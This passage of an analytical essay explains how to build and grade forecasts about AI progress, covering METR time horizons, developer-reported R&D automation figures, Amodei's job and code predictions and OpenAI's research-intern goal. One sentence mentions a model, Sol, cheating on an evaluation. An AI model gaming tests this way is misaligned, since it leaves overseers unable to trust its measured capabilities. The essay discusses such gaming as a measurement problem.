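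| No measurement | "Void if METR publishes no reliable horizon for any model released in the question's last six months." |

The last clause matters because METR doesn't test every model. As of August 2026, its public list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Without the clause, a reader could conclude that AI hadn't progressed when METR had only lacked the staff to test new models.

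The adjustment in the fourth clause requires models that METR has measured on both task sets. If their horizons are typically 1.2 times as long on the new set, an 80-hour threshold becomes 96 hours. The writer should also set a minimum number of such models, perhaps five, because GPT-5's 55 percent rise was far from typical. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11 percent, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell.

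### Measures that developers make themselves

AI companies can see how their own researchers use AI, which makes their figures unusually relevant to forecasts of self-improvement. But each company also chooses the definitions, collects the data and decides whether to publish, so these figures belong in a separate class. For example, the share of AI development work that Claude "leads" rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August 2026, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

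A share like this depends on how the company weights the work. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, Claude leads 26 that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26 percent of the tasks but only 3 percent of the hours. Sarma and colleagues propose another trigger for governments, the point when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anyone who wants to use Anthropic's index to identify that point must first decide whether "leads" means the same as "substantially automates".

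OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, reports success rates instead. Agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

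Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. At 80 percent success, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The tenfold advantage of experts who know the project could explain much of the gap, but would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. His conclusion is compatible with the doubling at lower success rates, because agents may be improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

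OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, so a question should use only one of the two reports. It should also state whether a success with human help counts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in the September data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

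Anthropic let an outside group, METR, check a related figure by working with its internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index gave 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain.

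The check added scrutiny that a company's announcement can't supply. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It treated informal staff polls, in which employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, as very weak evidence. It also warned that the index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders still disagree about the cause. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

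Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, since OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

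The estimate also depends on which models count. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 in around six weeks, with the last increase coming from the addition of unreleased models. Naam describes Anthropic's safety threshold as AI doubling the pace of progress. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it can't establish whether Anthropic has passed that threshold. The company told investors that no existing model had, but Cotra, after reading METR's report, thought it looked as if one already had. Because of such disagreements, a question about the threshold has to name who decides whether it has been crossed.

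Outsiders could provide a stronger check on the R&D Automation Index by rating a random sample of the work without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated 200 tasks and found that Claude led 24 percent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That would be precise enough to confirm that the share is far above 1 percent and well below 50 percent, but not to confirm a rise from 22 to 26 percent. Anthropic would also have to keep its categories fixed and commit to publishing on set dates, even when the figure falls.

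OpenAI has since suggested a measure that requires less judgement. Its proposal, which thezvi discussed in *AI #197* in December 2026, is to track the perplexity of its base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The model takes no actions in this test, so it can't cheat as Sol did. But perplexity leaves out everything that later training and tools add, and outsiders could compare companies only if they all used the same unseen text and split it into units the same way.

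## Choosing measures of real-world effects

A model could get the top score on every benchmark without anyone losing a job, so forecasts about work and the economy need their own measures. Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs is a useful example because it has numbers and a time limit but could mean several things. On 28 May 2025, Axios reported his view that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

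### The wording of the warning

The article puts neither figure in quotation marks, so both are the reporters' paraphrase. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei imagined a world with a cure for cancer and 10 percent economic growth where "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that isn't a forecast of unemployment, because more than a third of American adults already don't have jobs. Only about 62 percent are working or looking for work, and many of the rest are retired or studying. The paraphrase is therefore a better starting point for a question.

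Amodei gave no probability, and he told Axios that "the first step is warn", so the record should label his statement as both a possibility and a warning. Because he said "could", he won't strictly have been wrong if unemployment is still about 4 percent in 2030, but readers can still check whether the harm he warned of occurred. Graders should use his May 2025 statement, because his framing has since shifted considerably, according to Fortune (2026).

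Counting from the article's date, "one to five years" means 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. No spike had occurred by the start of that window, but one at any point within it would satisfy the forecast. The last monthly unemployment rate that counts is the one for May 2030, due in June. Amodei was addressing the US government, so American data are the natural choice.

The warning contains two separate forecasts, and losing half of entry-level jobs would not by itself imply unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the employees. About 57 percent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models can most easily take over or speed up. If half of the young workers in these occupations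 lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would rise by less than 3 points, to about 7 percent. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but reaching 10 to 20 percent would still probably require large losses among experienced staff.

### Four readings

Axios described the order in which the losses might come. Companies would stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the workers they have. On that account, vacancies should fall first and unemployment should rise last. Here is a question for each reading, with a deadline of May 2030:

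| Reading | Question | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Does the US rate reach 10.0% in any month from June 2026? | 4.1% in October 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Employment | Do 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations have half the jobs they would have if they had kept pace with their less-exposed peers? | July 2025 | Stanford's AI Economic Indicators, which use ADP data |
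| Vacancies | Do adverts for white-collar jobs needing no more than a year's experience fall by half? | Average for the year to May 2025 | A job-advert database chosen in advance |
| Tasks | Does AI do at least half of the work that entry-level office staff did in 2025? | A survey of their tasks in 2025 | The same survey, repeated |

The employment question is closest to the claim about AI that could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". The tasks question is furthest from that claim, since someone whose work is half automated still has a job.

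The baseline for employment makes a large difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and find a 19 percent gap for young workers in exposed jobs by June 2026. But the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, soon after Amodei spoke, so these workers have lost only about another 5 percent since then (1 − 0.81 ÷ 0.85). At that pace, the loss since July 2025 will be about 22 percent by May 2030, less than half of what the warning describes. Using the 2022 baseline would credit Amodei with losses that happened before his forecast.

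Job openings are quick to measure but hard to interpret. US openings in October 2026 were the highest in more than two years, according to The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026), but that total covers every kind of job. Job adverts can also become a worse guide to hiring over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

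LEAP's panelists forecast a narrower measure, the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who have at most a year's experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* puts the share at 7 percent in late 2025, when the survey ran, down from 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7 percent, reaching 7.8 percent at the end of 2040, while superforecasters expected 10 percent by then.

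That share has already fallen by more than half, but it doesn't measure how many juniors lost the chance of a job. Suppose a company used to hire 1,000 people a year, 150 of them juniors, and juniors now make up 7 percent of its hires. If it now hires 500 people, 35 are juniors, and junior hiring has fallen by 77 percent. If it hires 2,000, 140 are juniors, and junior hiring has fallen by only 7 percent. The panel's forecast also doesn't isolate AI's effect, since some members expected AI to keep the share low and others pointed to the wider economy.

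### The path to 10 percent

The US unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in September 2026. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, it would have had to rise by an average of 0.13 percentage points a month for 44 months. *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.1 percent in October, so it would now have to rise by an average of 0.14 points a month for 43 months. Reaching 20 percent by the same date would take an average rise of 0.37 points a month.

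Other recent figures don't show the start of a rise. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, including 70,000 in professional and business services, a sector with many white-collar jobs. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in late November, the fewest in a week since 1969. One economist quoted there called the number "good, but difficult to trust", because Thanksgiving disrupts the seasonal adjustment.

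A steady path is only a benchmark, though, because unemployment usually rises in jumps. In spring 2020, the pandemic pushed it above 14 percent within two months. Stable unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2029. The pandemic also shows that the rate can pass 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates in December 2026, which could raise unemployment regardless of AI's effects.

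### The evidence on young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence of an effect so far. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

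The change came from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6 percent, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu, and separately the OECD, found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models arrived. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming argues that junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a likelier cause than AI. Remote work makes training juniors more costly, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people.

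Most of these findings are compatible, because they measure different things. The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who can't get a programming job counts as employed if they work in a café or become a nurse instead, and usually isn't in the labour force if they stay at university. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that fit this explanation. Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6 percent, but 42 percent were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree.

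Growth in some jobs can also hide losses in others. In the ADP data, the fall in AI-exposed jobs took about 6 percentage points off total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, and growth in other jobs added back about 4. Their total employment was only 1.9 percent lower, which a survey of young people in general would barely detect.

The timing can be reconciled too. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, mostly before ChatGPT's release, so a researcher looking for a sudden break in November 2022 may find none. But the decline continued for more than three years after that, leaving young workers in these jobs about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. The end of the boom can't explain this further decline, although remote work might.

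Comparing unemployment among young graduates and young people without degrees will understate AI's effect if AI affects both groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* uses this comparison to argue that AI is probably not the cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among those without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. But many exposed jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, don't require a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that few graduates do, employment fell in the most exposed ones.

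### Did AI cause it?

Whether unemployment reached 10 percent and whether AI caused it should be separate questions, because only the first can be answered from official statistics. The second depends on how many people would have had jobs without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate this by comparing workers who are more exposed to AI with workers who are less exposed.

Suppose that by 2030 unemployment has risen by 9 points in occupations exposed to AI, which employ 40 percent of workers, and by 5 points in the rest. The overall rise is 6.6 points (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5), which takes the rate from 4.1 to 10.7 percent. The extra 4 points in exposed occupations account for 1.6 points of that rise (0.4 × 4), or about a quarter. A grader could then record that the unemployment forecast came true and that AI probably caused a minority of the rise. This share may be too low, because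 people who lose exposed jobs compete for other jobs and spend less, which raises unemployment in the other occupations too.

This comparison only works if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several reasons why they might not have, using regressions that compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Adjustment | Gap for 22–25-year-olds |
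|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, and the pattern also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work mattered much more, but they used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payroll records, and measured seniority by job role instead of age. The two explanations may also overlap, since firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

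The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. It may also remove effects unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to graduates' studies. The 9- and 18-point estimates are best treated as a range for the gap linked to exposure, and even the 9 points may not all come from AI. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

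The best evidence that AI caused the fall is that the decline occurred in jobs where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Jobs where they mostly use it as an aid had no similar decline. Remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain that difference. The evidence isn't proof, because jobs that are easy to automate also differ in other ways, and the researchers call their results descriptive, not causal.

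The size of the effect is also uncertain outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, which include much of the white-collar work Amodei was talking about, the gap was nearly the same in both sources, at more than 20 points.

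Employers' explanations for job cuts offer more direct evidence, but they are unreliable. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted 193,226 announced US job cuts since 2023 in which the employer cited AI, and Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs since May of that year. The two counts overlap by an unknown amount, so they can't simply be added together. Even if every employer was right about the cause and nobody found another job, AI would have put about 200,000 people out of work, or about 0.1 percent of the American labour force.

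Companies have reasons to misreport why they lay people off. For example, blaming AI may please investors more than admitting to weak sales. Counts of announced layoffs also miss the main change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because companies can stop hiring juniors without announcing it.

Surveys of employers can compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. According to Infobae, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11 percent of those using AI had cut staff, against 12 percent of those not using it. Only 9 percent of the AI users that had cut staff said AI played an important role in the cuts, which is about 1 percent of all AI users. Firms that adopt AI may be healthier to begin with, though, so similar rates of job cuts don't rule out an effect of AI on jobs.

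A question about whether AI caused a change needs judges, such as five labour economists with different views, to decide whether AI accounts for most of the change, a smaller part or none. The question should also specify the comparison group and the adjustments in advance, because even a routine choice, such as whether to adjust for education, can halve the estimated effect.

### Traps in the data

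Survey results can change because the wording of the question changed. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the share answering yes jumped from about 10 percent to about 18 percent when the bureau changed the question in November 2025. A company that uses AI only in its accounts department, for example, might say no to a question about making products and yes to a question about its operations in general. Employ America gives the share in September 2023 as 3.7 percent. A chart that joins these figures would show adoption growing almost fivefold, although it grew less than threefold under the old wording. The cleanest way to join two versions of a question is to ask half of the businesses one version and half the other at the same time, then measure the difference.

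Population estimates cause a similar problem. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration, which altered the weights in the 2024 American Community Survey. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the gap for young workers rose from 2.2 to 4.7 points. The bureau recommends comparing percentages rather than totals between years, and question writers should do the same.

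Monthly labour figures come from samples, and the first estimates often change. The government revised its estimate of jobs added in September 2026 from 29,000 to 60,000, and its August estimate from 133,000 to 186,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally treats a monthly change in the unemployment rate as statistically significant only if it is about 0.2 points or more. If the rate rose 0.14 points a month, it would reach 10 percent by May 2030, but the rise would take two or three months to detect. A question should use a three-month average or specify which release counts.

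Revenue is another common measure of adoption. AI companies often quote it as a run rate, which converts recent revenue into an annual figure. Cotra once mistook such a figure for a year's total. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended, whereas a run rate assumes that no customer leaves. Run rates can also be hard to compare between companies, because one may count everything a customer pays through a reseller while another counts only its own share. Both kinds of revenue show how much customers spend on AI, but not whether they produce more.

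### Activity is not output

AI can greatly increase the amount of work people do while increasing the benefits of that work much less. In September 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.15). Some of the extra code may improve each release, some may be awaiting human review, and some may be unnecessary. The 180 percent increase is the top of a range, so the gap between growth in coding and growth in releases is probably smaller in the typical case.

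Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. People have limited time to try new programs, so a 30 percent increase in releases could mostly spread the same users across more products. An improved program may also be worth more to its existing users without attracting new ones, and companies write a lot of software that outsiders can't download. Still, a forecast that AI will make programmers several times as productive should refer to something customers use or pay for, because code and releases can multiply without benefiting anyone. The share of working hours in which people use AI has the same problem, because it measures activity whether or not the hours are well spent.

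### Matching claims to indicators

The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the smallest change each indicator can detect. For the ADP data, the threshold is about twice the standard error, which measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. The threshold rises from 7 to 10 points after adjusting for education, so the adjusted gap of 9 points is just too small to be clear evidence. The figure for junior hires assumes a count of 1,000 hires a year.

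| Type of claim | Indicator | Delay | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Monthly unemployment rate | About a week after the month ends | 0.2 points in a month |
| Slower job growth | Monthly payroll count | About a week, then revisions | About 120,000 jobs in a month |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Employment of young workers in exposed jobs, from ADP | About two months | A gap of 7 points between most and least exposed |
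| Less junior hiring | Juniors' share of new hires | Up to a year | 2 points between years |
| AI caused the job losses | The ADP gap, adjusted for education | A year or more | A gap of 10 points, and the cause may still be unclear |
| Businesses are adopting AI | Census survey of businesses | Weeks | Unclear; new wording alone added 8 points |
| AI companies are growing | Booked revenue | One to two months after each quarter | Small changes in sales, but none in customers' output |
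| AI raises useful output | Sales or use of finished products, compared with similar firms without AI | Months to years | Depends on how similar the firms are |

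## Grading a claim when its date has passed

Someone has to grade a forecast against the evidence once its deadline has passed. Even a claim with a number and a date can have several reasonable readings.

If a claim can be read in more than one way, the grader should write down each reading, and the evidence that would settle it, before looking at the outcome. Each reading then gets its own grade. A claim that came true for one company but failed for the industry, for example, gets two grades, because "half right" would describe neither result well.

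Five verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| True | The event happened by the deadline |
| False | The deadline passed and the event hasn't happened |
| Late | The event happened, but after the deadline |
| Can't be settled | The evidence is missing, or the wording doesn't allow a decision |
| Open | The deadline hasn't passed |

A claim graded "false" at its deadline can still come true years later, so the record needs one verdict for the deadline and another for what has happened since. If someone's predictions usually come true a year late, readers can add a year to the date in that person's next forecast.

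At least two people other than the forecaster should grade each claim separately. They should publish all their verdicts with reasons, including those they disagree on, so that a reader who interprets the claim differently can change the grade without redoing the research.

### Ninety percent of code

Dario Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs, he described a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what a program is for and how it should be designed.

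The 90 percent claim is a prediction with a deadline of 10 September 2025. The claim about essentially all code is only a possibility, because he said "may". People often repeat it as a firm prediction, as Redwood Research noted in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025).

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He was using programming as an example of what AI would do to work in general, so "all code" is the natural reading. Redwood Research graded the claim for Anthropic's code alone and called that reading charitable. Amodei also didn't say what counts as code. It could be everything people and models write, including scripts run once and deleted, or only merged code, meaning code added to a product's shared codebase. The 90 percent could be an average or a level that some teams reach.

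Applied to all code, the claim was false at the deadline. A few days before the six months were up, two reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that made it into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures are in the same range. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025. It also cites a study in the journal *Science* that found AI had written about 29 percent of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. One start-up founder told The Information that 90 percent wouldn't surprise him for the visible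 parts of websites and apps, but that the share was much lower for the software behind them.

The all-code reading is harder to grade after that. The technology blog Daring Fireball had set a reminder to check the claim a year later, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger instead concluded that AI may well have written 90 percent or more of that day's lines of code. This was a guess not based on any measurement, so the right verdict for March 2026 is "can't be settled".

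### Anthropic's own code

Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025 in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. He said the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. The original claim was about "the code". Amodei narrowed it first to Anthropic and some of its partners, then to many teams, and each change made the claim easier to meet.

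Redwood Research concluded from these remarks and private conversations with staff that only a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90 percent. It put the average for merged code at "more like 50%".

| Date | Who | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Not specified |
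| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | "Many teams" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged code, company average |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" | The whole company |
| January 2026 | A company spokesperson | 70–90% | The whole company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | Includes scripts and experimental code |

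Redwood Research's estimate was partly hearsay, but Anthropic's later figures support it. A straight line from 3 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in May 2026 passes through 44 percent in October 2025. Use of a new tool rarely grows in a straight line, so this is only a rough check.

Some of the differences in the table come from what people counted. Redwood Research thought that AI's share of all useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts, was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 as early as October 2025. Anthropic explained the last two rows in the same way in a footnote to its June essay. It also called the 80 percent figure conservative, because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.

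The grade can depend on whether automatically generated code counts toward the total. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, another program generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude's share is 82 percent of all lines, but 91 percent of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote (82 ÷ 90). It therefore meets a 90 percent threshold only if the automatically generated lines are excluded.

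Here are the grades for each reading:

| Reading | By 10 September 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| All code that reaches production | False | Can't be settled |
| All code, including drafts | False | Can't be settled |
| Anthropic's merged code, on average | False | Over 80% by May 2026; 90% unconfirmed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Can't be settled | Probably true by June 2026 |
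| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True |

Amodei's claim was "probably true" at the deadline only on the most generous reading, and few listeners in March 2025 would have understood him that way. He was right about the direction, since Anthropic's share rose from almost nothing to more than 80 percent in fifteen months. Redwood Research took his median to be about four and a half months and expected the actual time to be 9 to 15 months, on a reasonable reading of Anthropic's code, which would make his forecast two to three times too fast.

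The forecast that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 can't turn out false, because it only states a possibility. If it is graded as a firm prediction, Cherny's January figure of "pretty much 100%" would make it nearly true for Anthropic, but the spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90 percent, reported in the same article, would not. Cherny hadn't typed any code himself for over two months, and people in that position may overestimate how typical they are.

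Amodei has since graded his own longer-term forecasts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be reasonable for the overall trend, which he was discussing, but it would be useless for the code forecast. If a six-month forecast is allowed to be two years late, nobody can mark it wrong until two and a half years after it was made.

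Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's words "absolutely true" than by the missed date. It also worried that its criticism would discourage people from making specific predictions, since a forecaster who stays vague never gets a bad grade. A fair scorecard should therefore list vague claims too, marked "can't be settled", so readers can see who avoided being graded.

### What the share of code implies about productivity

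Programmers would get ten times as much done when AI writes 90 percent of the code only if they did nothing but write code and every line were equally useful.

Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI takes over 90 percent of the writing and needs no supervision, the same work takes 64 percent of a week (100 − 0.9 × 40), so the engineer is only 1.56 times as fast. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

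AI also adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. If people keep typing as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many, AI's share is 90 percent, even though it has replaced no human work. Daring Fireball suspected that this was happening across the industry, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a fifth of that code wasn't Claude's, that fifth would be 1.6 times the 2024 total (8 × 0.2). The number of hand-typed lines is lower than that, because the fifth includes automatic and unrecognised code, but it may not have fallen much since 2024.

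The additional code can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have done the work otherwise.

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader replied that a good company wouldn't merge low-value code, and that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In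 a randomised trial with the AI tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial doesn't show how large the gain is now.

In September 2025 Amodei complained that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right on this point. In the original interview he had said that programmers would become more productive as long as some parts of the work still needed them. A grader shouldn't mark a claim about code false because of what happened to jobs.

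### A goal graded by its author

OpenAI set itself a dated target and later announced that it had met it. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In a livestream that day, OpenAI also warned that "we may be completely wrong" about the dates, according to the forum post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* (2025). The record should therefore label the statement a goal, although The Information called it a "very specific prediction".

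The descriptions of the intern changed over the following year:

| Date | Description | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI research at the level of a research intern | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as The Information reported |
| March 2026 | Takes on a small number of specific research problems "by itself" | A reporter, describing OpenAI's plan |
| March 2026 | Does delegated tasks that would take a person a few days | Pachocki |
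| September 2026 | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |

The reporter's version comes from *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes Pachocki's version from the same month. Pachocki had used the standard of "a few days" six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it after the fact. The new elements are that the tasks must be well defined and that people direct the work, and both make the goal easier to reach. The comparison with a human intern, which provided the most obvious test, is gone.

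OpenAI based its announcement on its own measurements. The most quoted is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so a researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours adds three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents achieve anything. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats the figure as a measure of how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments, but the company had much more computing power than the year before.

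Success rates are better evidence. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and the rates generally rose between January and July. But people often had to step in on the longer tasks, and the announcement's text gives no success rate for tasks that take several days. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

| Reading | Grade in September 2026 |
|---|---|
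| Can do some well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction | Probably true |
| Takes on specific research problems by itself | Can't be settled; frequent interventions count against it |
| Works at the level of a human research intern | Can't be settled; OpenAI published no comparison |

A forecast that AI "can" do a task is easy to meet, because one success is enough. A company that hired an intern would want to know how often the intern's work was right and how much of a supervisor's time it took.

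OpenAI researcher Noam Brown came closest to making the missing comparison when he told The Information, before the deadline, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His opinion is relevant because he supervises such work, but he also works for the company that set the goal. In an outside test, researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked them to write their own papers. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the original authors reviewed the papers and judged the research below the standard of a top conference. The agents couldn't tell when they had solved a problem well enough. Few interns could write a top-conference paper either, so the result is stronger evidence about the 2028 goal than about the 2026 one.

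A fair test would take 60 real tasks of two or three days, assign each one at random to an intern or an agent, and have researchers grade the results without knowing who did the work. OpenAI could run it cheaply, but would need to publish the rules before starting. It should publish them well before March 2028, because "automated AI researcher" is at least as vague as "research intern". Not all of OpenAI's interests favour declaring success. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the weekend of the announcement, Pachocki also published a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown.

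### Grading by pace

A verdict of "false" doesn't show how far off a forecast was. The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027* by pace instead, comparing actual progress on each measure with the progress the scenario had described. A pace of 100 percent means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 50 percent means it is half as fast.

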